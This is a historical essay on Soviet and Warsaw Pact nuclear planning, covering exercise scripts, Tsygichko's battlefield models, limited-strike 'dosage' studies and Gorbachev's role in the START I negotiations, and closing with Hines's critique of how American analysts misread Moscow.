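The East German records cover many exercises that Soviet commanders led in the 1970s and 1980s, but they are not war plans. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that until Gorbachev's time the exercises always included an offensive that would reach the English Channel in a few days. Some included selective nuclear strikes. Those with East German troops usually stopped after the second salvo of the first nuclear strike, so they offered little practice in the exchange of small strikes and offers that would follow, which Western theorists considered the important part.

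The best-known Polish document is a map of an exercise called "Seven Days to the River Rhine". Poland's defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, showed it to reporters in November 2005. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Poland risks Russia's wrath with nuclear-attack map* (2005), it dates from 1979 and shows a Warsaw Pact response to a NATO attack. Red mushroom clouds mark Soviet strikes on cities including Bonn, Hamburg, Munich and Brussels, and blue clouds mark NATO strikes on Warsaw, Prague and other places. The Independent describes a line of NATO strikes across Poland, meant to stop a second wave of Soviet troops moving west. The press reports give an estimate of about two million Polish dead but no total for the weapons.

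Sikorski described the exercise as a defensive "counter-attack" that went all the way to the Atlantic. But the New York Sun's *World War III Seen Through Soviet Eyes* notes that on the map the troops stop at the Rhine and no bombs fall on Britain or France, perhaps because it shows a limited war game and not a full invasion plan. Sikorski's government also had a political reason to release the map, which was to show that Moscow had been willing to sacrifice Poland.

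Other Polish exercises started in much the same way. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Operational Directive from a Military Exercise* (1979), a script from June that may or may not belong with the map, begins with a conventional NATO attack on East Germany and the Baltic region. In another, the National Security Archive's *Situation No. 1, 05.00 hrs, 20/4 (Outline 3)*, NATO gets 55 nuclear weapons through to Poland despite heavy losses to air defences. The exchange also includes 86 strikes on the United States, totalling 180 megatons, so the planners evidently did not expect the war to stay in Europe.

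| Document | What it is | Who attacks first in it | Nuclear weapons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak plan, 1964 | War plan for one front | NATO, with nuclear weapons | Up to 131 by the Czechoslovak Front |
| East German records, 1970s and 1980s | Papers from many exercises | NATO, which also prepares first for nuclear use | Varied; usually no further than a second salvo |
| "Seven Days to the River Rhine", 1979 | Map of an exercise | NATO | Strikes on cities on both sides; no published total in the press reports |

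A scenario that opens with a NATO attack is weak evidence of what Soviet planners expected. A. Ross Johnson, in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP e-Dossier No. 20* (2010), notes that war gamers in both alliances struggled to invent a believable start to a war, so they usually chose an accident or an unprovoked attack. Waldemar Wójcik, a Polish officer who appeared with Sikorski, said that the doctrine of the day required the Warsaw Pact to be peace-loving. He had seen maps at the Pentagon that mirrored the Polish one.

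### First strike or preemption

The German Defence Ministry studied the East German records soon after unification. It reported that in many exercises of the late 1970s and early 1980s the Warsaw Pact had used nuclear weapons mainly to break through enemy defences, either in a surprise first strike or in a counterstrike. Heuser studied the same material and interpreted these strikes as preemptive, because in the exercise scripts NATO was always preparing to use nuclear weapons first. She concluded that Warsaw Pact planners took great care to avoid nuclear war unless the enemy was about to start one.

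General Gareev, who was responsible for training in the General Staff from 1974 to 1988, supported her reading. He said that the armed forces were forbidden to practise starting a nuclear war, and that exercises included nuclear strikes because the General Staff expected NATO to use them. He was defending his own work, but a January 1975 article in the restricted journal *Military Thought* had said that the political leaders had instructed the armed forces not to use nuclear weapons first.

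Former officers from both alliances and a few historians met in Stockholm on 24 and 25 April 2006 to discuss the alliances' war plans. Burr and Savranskaya cite this roundtable as further evidence that a first strike was never part of Soviet doctrine, and that all the models developed by Soviet military experts assumed NATO would strike first. The presence of men who had planned for the other side might have discouraged the Soviet participants from obvious inventions. But one Soviet participant, Tsygichko, had already been a leading witness for Hines, so the roundtable is only partly independent of the earlier interviews.

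The 1964 plan does not clearly support either interpretation of the later exercises. The planners wrote that NATO would strike first, but they seem to have allowed for little damage from a surprise nuclear attack. They counted the two sides' tanks, artillery and aircraft as roughly equal throughout the operation, and planned hospital beds for only 10,000 to 12,000 sick and wounded in the first two days.

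The CIA (1972) learned of another Czechoslovak plan from before August 1968, in which a messenger would bring the troops a code word and the time of attack, which was to coincide with the impact of the first mass nuclear strike. Officers could have known this time in advance only if their own side was choosing it. This does not prove an intention to strike first, because the troops would have followed the same orders if the strike had been preemptive or a response to NATO's. Luňák reports that the term "preemptive nuclear strike" entered Warsaw Pact discussions at about this time. Some contemporaries remembered a rule that three sources had to confirm NATO's preparations before such a strike.

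Heuser's reading of the East German papers is more convincing than the ministry's, but the difference between a first strike and preemption would have mattered less on the battlefield. General Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that in the early 1970s the General Staff expected that the United States would "always" use nuclear weapons if the Warsaw Pact tried to cross the Rhine. A successful Soviet offensive would therefore have prompted the preparations that Soviet forces planned to preempt. General Batenin said Soviet forces would look for crews fitting warheads to missiles and loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft. NATO might have done these things as a precaution, and Soviet officers would have had little time to find out whether it was preparing to strike.

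### Tsygichko's models of the battlefield

Czechoslovak planners of the early 1960s thought nuclear weapons would help an army advance quickly. A paper from about June 1963, since published by the National Security Archive, forecasts an average advance of 50 to 60 kilometres a day, and sometimes as much as 100. The General Staff was more cautious, but before the 1970s it too expected nuclear weapons to speed up an offensive, from 20–30 kilometres a day to 40 or 50.

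Tsygichko's department in military intelligence found the opposite. Between 1972 and 1979, he and other analysts built several models of a war in Europe to study how losses would affect the fighting and the supply of reserves. In one study, they varied the share of their nuclear arsenals that a front and the NATO army group facing it would use. When they used only 2 per cent, all operations in the model stopped for two days while the surviving commanders worked out whether they could regroup and continue. The Czechoslovak Front had 131 weapons, so 2 per cent would have been about three.

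In the models, heavier nuclear use had even worse results. If the two alliances had used 20 to 25 per cent of the nuclear weapons in Europe, they would have destroyed the main groups of forces and thrown millions of tons of toxic material into the air. Because the prevailing wind in Europe blows from west to east, strikes on all of NATO's airfields would have contaminated Eastern Europe and part of the Soviet Union.

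These results depended partly on an estimate that a blast pressure of 7 psi was enough to kill a person. Soviet scientists had based it on tests of explosions on animals in the late 1950s and early 1960s. American scientists put the average lethal pressure at 40 psi. If the American figure was closer to the truth, Tsygichko's models overestimated deaths among soldiers and may have shown the armies stopping too soon. But Gareev also said that, according to modelling from the early 1970s, nuclear use would halt all significant movement for several days.

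Tsygichko told Hines and colleagues that the analysts concluded that using nuclear weapons defeated the purpose of an operation and was generally self-destructive. A Western theorist of limited war might instead have seen those days as a chance to negotiate. Tsygichko divided Soviet officers into three groups. The analysts and planners believed the conclusion. The most senior generals did too, but they restricted the findings to very few readers and forbade further discussion. The generals who commanded armies in the field never saw the real figures and talked of attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes".

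He said the secrecy protected practical interests as well as the official belief in victory. Admitting that nobody could win would have undermined the case for building more missiles and threatened thousands of officers' posts. Meanwhile, the field commanders' exercises used scenarios in which a nuclear battle remained manageable. The General Staff kept findings it knew about out of Warsaw Pact exercises, so the exercises are a poor guide to what it privately expected.

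Tsygichko gave conflicting accounts of who had rejected his work. In 1990 he blamed the Defence Ministry's leaders, including Grechko and the chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, and said the Politburo left all military questions to them. In a 1993 manuscript he wrote that the General Staff had accepted the findings and sent them to the party's Central Committee, which rejected them and ordered new nuclear weapons for the European theatre. He was also not a neutral witness, having left the army in 1977 because he thought his superiors were suppressing or ignoring his department's best work.

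### The conventional offensive and the SS-20

If nuclear weapons would stop an offensive, the General Staff had to find a way to win without them. According to Danilevich, it steadily raised its estimate of how long the fighting could stay conventional.

| Period | Expected length of the conventional phase |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Hours or days |
| 1977 | Five or six days |
| 1979 | The whole first operation, as far as France |
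| 1980–81 | Possibly the whole war |

*Strategy of Deep Operations*, the secret manual that Danilevich's team wrote in these years, was largely a response to this problem. It replaced the mass nuclear strike of earlier plans with attacks by aircraft, airborne troops and conventionally armed missiles on NATO's airfields, nuclear stores and command posts. Fast armoured groups would then push through the gaps. Batenin said the first operation would cover 500 kilometres in five to seven days. This pace of 70 to 100 kilometres a day was faster than the General Staff had once expected even with nuclear weapons. By the end of the operation, he said, the attackers would have lost half their tanks, and half of the remaining force would have outrun its supplies.

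Batenin thought that the SS-20 missile, which the Soviet Union began to deploy in the late 1970s, made the strategy possible. It was accurate and hard to destroy, and it could reach all of Europe from the western Soviet Union. If NATO used nuclear weapons to avoid a conventional defeat, the SS-20 could do far more damage in return. Soviet planners hoped this prospect would make NATO hesitate during the first chaotic days, while Soviet troops captured most of its tactical nuclear weapons.

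Soviet officers gave their nuclear weapons in Europe a role that Western theory recommends, deterring the other side from using its own. Tsygichko said the Soviet Union built up these forces largely to make NATO less likely to use nuclear weapons first, so that the war would remain conventional and the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage. But Western theorists wanted nuclear deterrence to prevent a war, while this plan relied on it to help win one. Tsygichko's explanation may also have come after the decision, since by his own account the Central Committee ordered these weapons against the General Staff's advice.

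The strategy had a serious flaw even if the SS-20 worked as intended. A NATO commander who saw Soviet troops approaching his nuclear stores would have had to ask within days for permission to fire the weapons or lose them. A faster offensive would therefore have put more pressure on NATO to use nuclear weapons, which the SS-20 was supposed to prevent. Danilevich said NATO's exercises encouraged the General Staff, because in them the alliance had become much more cautious about nuclear weapons and seemed to expect a long conventional phase. NATO might have abandoned that caution after a Soviet breakthrough.

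According to Batenin, many in the General Staff believed in spring 1987 that the strategy finally had everything it needed. That December, Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished the SS-20. According to an account of the exercise Vltava-89 published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, by May 1989 some Warsaw Pact staffs had so little practice in nuclear planning that they no longer knew how to simulate the release of the weapons.

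### Small answering strikes

The General Staff also began to consider what to do if NATO used only a few nuclear weapons. Until 1976, its main scenario for a major war was a massive nuclear exchange followed by land operations to exploit the results. From that year, it gradually introduced a scenario with four periods: conventional fighting, limited nuclear strikes, a full-scale nuclear exchange and a concluding period. Planners expected the period of limited strikes to last several days at most.

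Danilevich described how officers worked through possible responses to small American strikes. If the Americans made 20 strikes, the Soviet side might answer with 10, 15 or 30. It might answer 200 battlefield strikes with 200 or 250. The planners generally preferred an equal number against similar targets, mostly military ones such as airfields, troops and command posts. In some exercises, the two governments also fought an imagined "diplomatic war", exchanging statements and trying to stop the escalation.

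This is close to what Western theorists had in mind. Soviet planners called it "dosage", and they seem to have understood the American idea well enough to work through it from both sides. Their disagreement with it shows in one package, which sent six missiles to targets in Europe and two to the continental United States so that the Americans could not fight a limited war entirely on other people's territory. The planners may have considered two missiles a proportionate reply, but an American president might well have disagreed after the first nuclear attack on the country. Danilevich admitted that the officers closest to this work did not know whether they could carry it out or how it would end.

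He was less clear about when the change happened. In 1990 he said that for most of the 1970s the General Staff had dismissed Western theories of escalation control as deception or the work of out-of-touch academics, and had begun to consider limited use only in 1979. In 1992 he said that the General Staff had fully given up "all against any" after the mid-1970s. The studies probably developed over several years, and he may have been dating different stages. In both interviews he called the results doubtful, either because hardly anyone believed that escalation could be controlled or because the officers were only guessing at what the Americans would do.

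Other witnesses denied that the Soviet Union had any limited options. General Korobushin said that the Strategic Rocket Forces neither planned nor practised selective strikes, and General Dvorkin said that to his knowledge their research institute had never studied such a scenario. Kataev, who had attended several high-level meetings where the subject came up, said that the party and military leaders there never accepted selective use, even on the battlefield.

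All of them could be telling the truth. A small group in the General Staff might have studied limited strikes without telling the people who would have to launch them. According to Gareev, a new command system in the early 1970s made it possible to launch missiles from individual sites rather than only all at once. But if Korobushin was right, the crews had never rehearsed a selective strike, and the political leaders had not approved one. In that case, Danilevich's packages were studies, far less developed than the ready-made options in the American war plan.

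The officers also disagreed among themselves. Batenin said that Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, opposed any form of limited nuclear war. Ogarkov was sure it would become unlimited, and he thought NATO would be more likely to start a limited war if it believed the Soviet Union might fight one. Marshal Akhromeev was more willing to consider selective strikes. Ogarkov's argument is a good reason to keep the studies secret, since the public threat of massive retaliation worked better if Washington did not know that Soviet officers were discussing alternatives.

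It is doubtful that Soviet leaders would have carried out that threat. Danilevich said it was official policy and the basis of practical planning, but he suspected that in a real war the leaders would have stopped to ask whether it was necessary. Tsygichko went further and said the General Staff had no plan for a massive response to a limited NATO strike on a Soviet ally. But he had left in 1977 and specialized in war in Europe, so Danilevich is the better witness on the intercontinental plans.

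Kataev was better placed than either of them to judge the politicians, because he had worked closely for years with the small group that decided security questions under Brezhnev. When Hines asked him about limited strikes in June 1993, he first repeated the party's rule that even one warhead on the Soviet Union would bring a full response. Hines interrupted to ask whether the leaders would really have launched the whole arsenal if the Americans had fired three missiles at isolated military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East, causing little other damage. Kataev stood up, struggled for an answer, and after a long pause said, "I just don't know."

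His answer shows only that a well-informed official could not predict the decision, not that Moscow secretly accepted controlled escalation. The leaders themselves may not have known what they would do. The General Staff rejected the belief that two governments could exchange nuclear strikes in measured steps and stop when they chose. It still studied how to answer a small strike with a small one, because it thought the Americans might launch one. By all accounts it never planned or practised starting such an exchange.

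This scepticism fits with an acceptance of mutual vulnerability. A planner who expects any nuclear war to grow until it destroys both countries has more reason to avoid one than a planner who thinks he can stop it after 20 explosions. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary when Washington adopted its limited options, hoped that Moscow would show restraint after a small American strike. But he thought that Soviet leaders who did not believe a nuclear war could be limited would still be deterred, because they would expect even a small strike to lead to all-out war.

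Danilevich regretted that Soviet politicians had never practised these decisions. He remembered hearing about an American war game on a confrontation over Iran, in which former secretaries of defence and, he thought, a former president had played the American side. He said it would have been a big step forward if someone could have made the Soviet leaders play the Soviet side. The leaders who would have had to choose between firing ten missiles and firing the whole arsenal had stayed away from such exercises since 1972 and had taken no part in the General Staff's work on that choice.

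## Strategic stability under Gorbachev and in the START talks

Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985 and took a much closer interest in nuclear strategy than Brezhnev had. Within a few years Soviet officials were using the vocabulary of American arms control, and in 1990 and 1991 the two governments signed texts naming "strategic stability" as a common aim. Moscow may therefore seem to have accepted Western deterrence theory late, which would fit Evangelista's view that it was slow to accept its vulnerability as permanent.

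Soviet leaders knew about the theory by 1967, as Kosygin's remarks in London that year showed. Gorbachev, however, listened to advisers who agreed with much of it. Scholars disagree about how far these advisers persuaded him, and how far he accepted American terms because the Soviet Union was running out of money.

### The scientists' channel

American and Soviet scientists had discussed missile defence since the first Pugwash conference on science and world affairs in 1957. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who later took part in such talks, describes them in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) as an occasional back channel between the governments. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. By von Hippel's account, two senior Soviet physicists, Lev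 Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government, which contributed to the treaty of 1972.

The dates leave room for doubt, because Kosygin was still attacking the American argument three years after those conversations. Soviet specialists were also learning from their own failures. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), a scientific committee of the Military-Industrial Commission decided by October 1967 that Avrora, the Soviet project for a national missile defence, could not work, and ended it. The committee's members may have heard the American argument from Artsimovich or Millionshchikov, or they may have based their decision only on Avrora's results.

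Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that such ideas spread between countries. In his account, an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with a common understanding of causes and effects, did much to create the international practice of arms control. Nobody had fought the kind of nuclear war that leaders feared, so their expectations depended on experts' theories and models. This explains well why experts mattered. But Soviet leaders had their own experts, including Mozzhorin and the General Staff's modellers, so similar conclusions in Moscow and Washington do not show that one side learned from the other.

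Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows contacts of this kind up to the end of the Cold War. He argues that the centralised Soviet state kept most outsiders away from policy, but those who reached the top leaders could change it quickly. This fits what happened after 23 March 1983, when President Reagan announced the missile shield that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

On 10 April a group of Soviet scientists attacked the missile-defence plan in *Pravda* as destabilising. Some of them were also puzzled and, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), asked American colleagues who had opposed missile defence whether they had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not, and a few weeks later its members were invited to Moscow.

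Their host was the fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who chaired a committee of Soviet scientists on arms control. His deputies included Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Institute for Space Research, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on the United States. In *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, an interview with Russian Peace and Democracy, von Hippel said he had first taken Kokoshin for a "minder" whose job was to keep politically naive scientists out of trouble. Kokoshin then became absorbed in the subject, and after the Cold War he served as a deputy defence minister of Russia.

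The Soviet scientists' question is good evidence that they knew the American argument against defences and remembered who had made it. It is weaker evidence that they believed the argument, because SDI threatened their country whatever they thought of deterrence theory.

Their work on deep cuts is more revealing. In 1987 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study of whether a nuclear balance could stay stable after radical reductions, and Sagdeev and von Hippel edited a book on how to make and verify such reductions. A balance between small arsenals is easier to upset than one between large arsenals. A defence that can stop 100 warheads makes little difference if 1,000 survive an attack, but it stops two-thirds of them if only 150 survive. A stable balance at low numbers therefore needs strict limits on defences, and missiles that are hard to find or carry only one warhead each.

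Recommending such a balance implies wanting both countries to keep forces that can survive an attack. This is closer to welcoming mutual vulnerability than anything the officers told Hines, though the scientists may have seen the balance only as a stage on the way to disarmament. They were also writing partly to win over foreign readers.

In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), von Hippel recalls of the Americans' hosts that "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know". He learned only after Gorbachev took power that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising the new leader. In November 1989 Physics Today introduced Velikhov as a personal adviser to Gorbachev and printed a photograph of him with an American scientist at Sary Shagan, the Soviet missile-defence test site.

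This is strong evidence of access, but it does not show what Velikhov told Gorbachev about deterrence or whether the advice changed a decision. Most of the testimony about his influence comes from participants. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, call Velikhov the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. Sagdeev, Velikhov's former deputy, is one of the four authors. Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, opened the subject by telling Velikhov that he had been an especially important "broker of ideas" between East and West. All of these people had reason to hope that their conversations had mattered.

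### Akhromeev and the American commanders

Soviet officers now met their American counterparts too. Marshal Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, joined the arms talks, and in July 1988 he toured American bases as the guest of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such visits may have made each side less afraid of the other, but they did not lead them to agree on strategy. In May 1988 Akhromeev accused Washington of trying to use "legal instruments to achieve military superiority over the USSR".

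He had some grounds for saying so. In October 1987 Crowe had told Reagan that the Americans were "nice guys", but added, "We want to affect their force structure."

These contacts also make it harder to interpret what Akhromeev told Hines about stability in 1991. By then he had spent several years negotiating with Americans who used the word constantly. He may have changed his mind or learned to express an old opinion in their terms.

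### Parity and reasonable sufficiency

Tsygichko dated the official adoption of parity to after 1985, and some American testimony supports him. Rod McDaniel, who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, told Hines that the president thought the Soviet Union rejected parity until Gorbachev began to change its position. The agreement between a Soviet analyst and an American president is some evidence for this date, although Reagan had justified his own build-up by saying that Moscow wanted superiority.

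Gorbachev soon went beyond parity. From 1986 he argued for "reasonable sufficiency", which meant keeping only the forces that defence required. A government applying this principle had to decide how many weapons it needed rather than count the other side's, and the Defence Council had avoided making that decision at Yalta in 1969. The phrase did not specify a number, so people who wanted very different arsenals could all use it.

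Gorbachev explained his reasoning in a heated Politburo debate in May 1987, which Cameron quotes. He said an enemy would not attack because it would suffer "an unacceptable retaliatory strike". If the Soviet Union insisted on matching the Americans rifle for rifle, he said, "then we can forget about building socialism". His argument is close to the American theorists' view that extra weapons are useless.

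This statement is better evidence of what Gorbachev believed than a speech would be, because he made it in private to colleagues, some of whom disagreed. But he was also arguing for less spending on weapons, which gave him a reason to believe that the country already had enough.

Gorbachev did not welcome mutual vulnerability as a lasting arrangement either. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan appeared to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons, before the deal collapsed over limits on SDI. Gorbachev seems to have believed that neither side could escape destruction while the weapons existed, and to have wanted to abolish them for that reason. Reagan hoped to end the vulnerability through defences as well as abolition.

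### Two meanings of strategic stability

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) began in 1982, broke off at the end of 1983 and resumed in 1985 as part of broader talks on nuclear and space weapons. They produced the START I treaty in July 1991. Many scholars believe the treaty resulted from a shared understanding of stability. Cameron argues instead that each government used the term "stability" to promote limits on the other's weapons, and that the American meaning prevailed in the treaty.

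He starts from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They wanted arms control to reduce the advantage of firing first and the penalty for waiting by limiting defences and accurate missiles, and by favouring weapons that could survive an attack.

According to Cameron, American officials gradually narrowed the meaning of "stability". Under Nixon, the officials who used the word mostly wanted both sides to show restraint. During the 1970s, their opponents took it over to describe the threat from heavy Soviet ICBMs. Reagan's first proposal for the talks, in November 1981, did not mention stability, but his speech at Eureka College in May 1982 did, after months of pressure from the nuclear freeze movement. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had advised him in April that he needed a dramatic proposal to put him "on the side of the Angels".

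American officials treated weapons that could survive an attack as stabilising, and said much less about whether those weapons could destroy Soviet forces. This suited the United States. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, most of them in silos, while the United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and half on submarines. American officials also treated SDI as stabilising. Reagan said that defences could one day provide "a truly lasting stability" to replace the one based on the threat of retaliation.

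Gallagher's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* also distinguishes the logic that arms control thinkers in Cambridge, Massachusetts developed in the 1960s from the logic the Reagan administration used. The dispute was therefore partly among Americans, and a Soviet official who wanted to accept "Western theory" in the 1980s would have had to choose between the two.

Soviet negotiators were slow to adopt the term "strategic stability". Their usual slogan was "equality and equal security". In 1982 Brezhnev mentioned stability mainly to object that the American plan breached it. The Soviet government used the word more actively in 1983, as part of its campaign against SDI. In January 1985 both governments agreed that the new talks should aim to strengthen strategic stability.

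To the Soviets, strategic stability meant preserving each side's ability to retaliate by limiting defences and stopping the new generation of accurate American weapons. Cameron finds their version closer to Schelling and Halperin's than the American one was. It was just as convenient, since the proposed limits fell mostly on technologies in which the United States was ahead. In 1986 a Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". He was right that the Americans were being selective, but so was Moscow in opposing special cuts in those missiles, because a silo-based missile with ten warheads is both a dangerous weapon and a tempting target, as the example of countries A and B shows.

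### The weapons in dispute

Cameron compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the final treaty on five issues.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Outcome in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits, and no link to cuts in offensive weapons | New limits as a condition of those cuts | No new limits and no link |
| Heavy ICBMs | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Cut by half, to 154 missiles with 1,540 warheads |
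| Air-launched cruise missiles | Permit them | Ban those with a range over 600 km | Permitted, under generous counting rules |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban those with a range over 600 km | Separate pledges to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, without verification |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban them | Permit them | Permitted, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 heavy ICBMs, and Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik to halve that number. An internal Soviet analysis had warned that the American system of limits would mean the "complete and expensive destruction of the structure of our strategic forces" while leaving the American structure alone. Crowe's remark to Reagan confirms that the Soviet analysts had understood the purpose of the limits.

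The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules for bombers allowed both to deploy more. The United States could have 150 bombers that counted as carrying ten long-range nuclear cruise missiles each, although its main type could carry 20. It could therefore deploy 3,000 missiles that counted as 1,500. The Soviet Union could have 180 bombers that counted as carrying eight each but could carry 16. That allowed 2,880 missiles, though Soviet analysts expected their country to deploy only about 1,600. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead however many bombs it carried. Crowe said he was not sure he could explain why the Soviets had agreed to that.

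The Soviet analysts estimated that the United States would be able to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials thought the gap could be larger, with as many as 9,500 for the United States and about 7,000 for the Soviet Union.

The main Soviet success was on mobile ICBMs. American officials admitted privately that these missiles were potentially much more survivable than those in silos, which should have made them stabilising by the American definition. The officials objected to them partly because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. This objection comes close to stating an aim of undermining the Soviet deterrent, which Glaser had found largely missing from Green's evidence. However, Washington later dropped its demand for a ban. The treaty then restricted the missiles to small areas in normal times and required notice before they dispersed.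 Cameron argues that these rules made them easier to find.

Cameron's evidence is much fuller for Washington than for Moscow. He relies heavily on the State Department's published volume of documents on START, which includes minutes of Reagan's meetings with his advisers. For Soviet thinking he uses notes from the Politburo, memoirs and Kataev's papers. He cites four items from those papers, one of them a letter from the American secretary of state. The papers show well enough that Soviet officials knew what they were conceding, but they are a small sample of what the ministries wrote.

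### The joint statement of June 1990

On 1 June 1990, at a summit in Washington, the US and Soviet governments issued a joint statement on future talks and on "further enhancing strategic stability". They said the next round should make forces more survivable, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses".

The first two aims could have come from Schelling and Halperin. The third left the main disagreement open, because a Soviet official could read an "appropriate" relationship as strict limits on defences, while an American could read it as room for more of them. The Soviet estimate that the United States would end up with almost a thousand more warheads comes from a paper written for the same summit. In August 1990 the foreign minister, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and two colleagues signed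 a draft plan for the next talks. According to Cameron, Gorbachev's advisers saw those talks as a chance to fix START's faults, including the lack of limits on defences. They had not accepted the American meaning of stability, even though they were about to sign a treaty that reflected it.

In the START I preamble, the two parties declared that their interests required "the strengthening of strategic stability". At the Moscow summit where he signed the treaty, Gorbachev described stability in terms of "military parity" and "equality". He also suggested to President George H. W. Bush a new concept of stability that would extend to European politics, southern Africa, China and India. Bush answered the points one by one without mentioning the concept. A year later General Colin Powell, Crowe's successor, told the Senate that the treaty allowed the United States to seek "further stability" through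 missile defence, which was one of the chief threats to stability in the Soviet sense of the term.

A shared term in a signed text is poor evidence of a shared belief. Negotiators often choose a term because each government can interpret it differently at home. The text does show that both sides found the term useful and that Soviet officials knew it well enough to argue about it. To learn what Soviet officials believed, historians need papers in which those officials explained the concept to one another and applied it to Soviet weapons as well as American ones.

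### Persuasion and weakness

Cameron concludes that both governments used strategic stability as "rhetorical window dressing" and that it played no significant independent part in the outcome. Some of his own evidence suggests this conclusion is too strong. Experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry supported cuts in silo-based missiles with many warheads because they thought such missiles were increasingly vulnerable to an American first strike and therefore destabilising. They wanted to rely more on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

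These officials were applying Schelling and Halperin's reasoning to their own country's most important weapon. They seem to have believed it, whether they learned it from years of talks with Americans or worked it out from the vulnerability of Soviet silos, as Mozzhorin had in the 1960s.

Cameron also compares the treaty with opening positions, and negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. Moscow can hardly have expected a complete ban on long-range cruise missiles. The gap between the Soviet proposals of 1985 and the treaty shows that the Americans bargained better, or from a stronger position, but not what either side thought would prevent a war.

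The Soviet retreat on SDI is the hardest concession to interpret. In 1985 Moscow insisted on a ban on space weapons. In May 1986 it offered to accept a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, along with limits on SDI work, and at Reykjavik it reduced the period to ten years. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Americans that START no longer depended on a new agreement about space weapons. Cameron treats this as a defeat for the Soviet idea of stability.

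In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to Bush that they should set aside their argument over space weapons "for the time being". Velikhov and Sagdeev may have convinced him that a missile shield would never stop a determined attack, in which case he could let the Americans waste their money on one. American scientists had made the same argument in 1964, and a leader who accepted it would have believed that mutual vulnerability was permanent. But Gorbachev proposed only to postpone the dispute, and the Soviet side declared that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty. That reservation would have made little sense if everyone in Moscow had been sure that defences could not work.

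Economic need is a simpler explanation for much of what Gorbachev conceded after 1988. Earlier he had expected the Americans to match his concessions, because he thought Western governments were also struggling with the cost of the arms race. Cameron calls this mirror-imaging, the same error that Team B had found in American analysts. By May 1990 Gorbachev was complaining to Secretary of State James Baker that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". As the Soviet economy collapsed, he needed cuts in military spending and then Western aid. In the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last disputes in the START talks before the G-7, the group of leading Western economies, met in London.

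Parts of the Soviet military supported the concessions for reasons of their own. From 1987 the air force backed the generous rules for bombers because it hoped for new aircraft and a larger role. By late 1991 it knew the money was not coming and turned against the treaty.

The case that Western deterrence theory persuaded Moscow is therefore strongest for the scientists, the Foreign Ministry's experts and, to some extent, Gorbachev himself. Persuasion explains why Gorbachev thought he could safely give up so many weapons. It explains much less well why the treaty restricted American cruise missiles and submarines so lightly, since Soviet negotiators had argued for most of the decade that strategic stability required tighter limits on them.

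## Chinese decision-makers and the Western idea of an AI race

### Why American analysts misread Moscow

In his thesis, Hines also tried to explain why American analysts had misjudged the Soviet Union. He had a stake in the question, because he had spent the 1980s losing arguments to the colleagues he was criticising. He excused them for not knowing what nobody in Washington could have known, such as Brezhnev's distress at the 1972 exercise. But he thought many analysts with access to secret material had been certain of their views despite usually having enough evidence to at least doubt them.

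One mistake was to assume that the Soviet leadership had a single view. Keldysh and Grechko wanted opposite things in 1969, and some evidence of both positions reached the West. Analysts who believed the leadership was unanimous accepted the statements they expected and dismissed the rest as propaganda. These dismissals were easy to defend because Soviet propagandists did stage some debates.

In the early 1980s, some analysts also quoted Soviet writings from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were current doctrine. Hines allowed that an old quotation could show that Soviet officers had once held a view, but it could not show that they still held it twenty years later.

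Analysts also compared different kinds of writers. Soviet generals published books about how to fight a war, while the Americans who wrote publicly about nuclear weapons were mostly political scientists and lawyers interested in preventing one. American war plans and Soviet leaders' fear of war were secret, so anyone who compared only the published work would have concluded that the United States wanted to deter a war and the Soviet Union wanted to fight one.

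Hines thought the most damage came from a dispute among American strategists over whether the United States should prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war. Few wanted to argue for this openly, because it would have frightened voters and helped Soviet propaganda, so they argued about the Soviet Union instead. Those who favoured deterrence alone tended to find that Moscow wanted deterrence, and those who wanted more preparation found that Moscow was preparing to fight. Team B had accused other analysts of mirror-imaging, but Hines thought its members had done something similar by attributing to Moscow the strategy they wished Washington had.

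Hines's best evidence comes from a senior strategist who had worked on the official estimates and who admitted that frustration with American policy had made him keener to portray the Soviets as "war-fighters". Hines does not name him, and one man's admission does not prove the motives of a whole school. But Hines also says that the State Department's analysts, whose conclusions were closer to his own, attributed to Moscow the policy they preferred for Washington.

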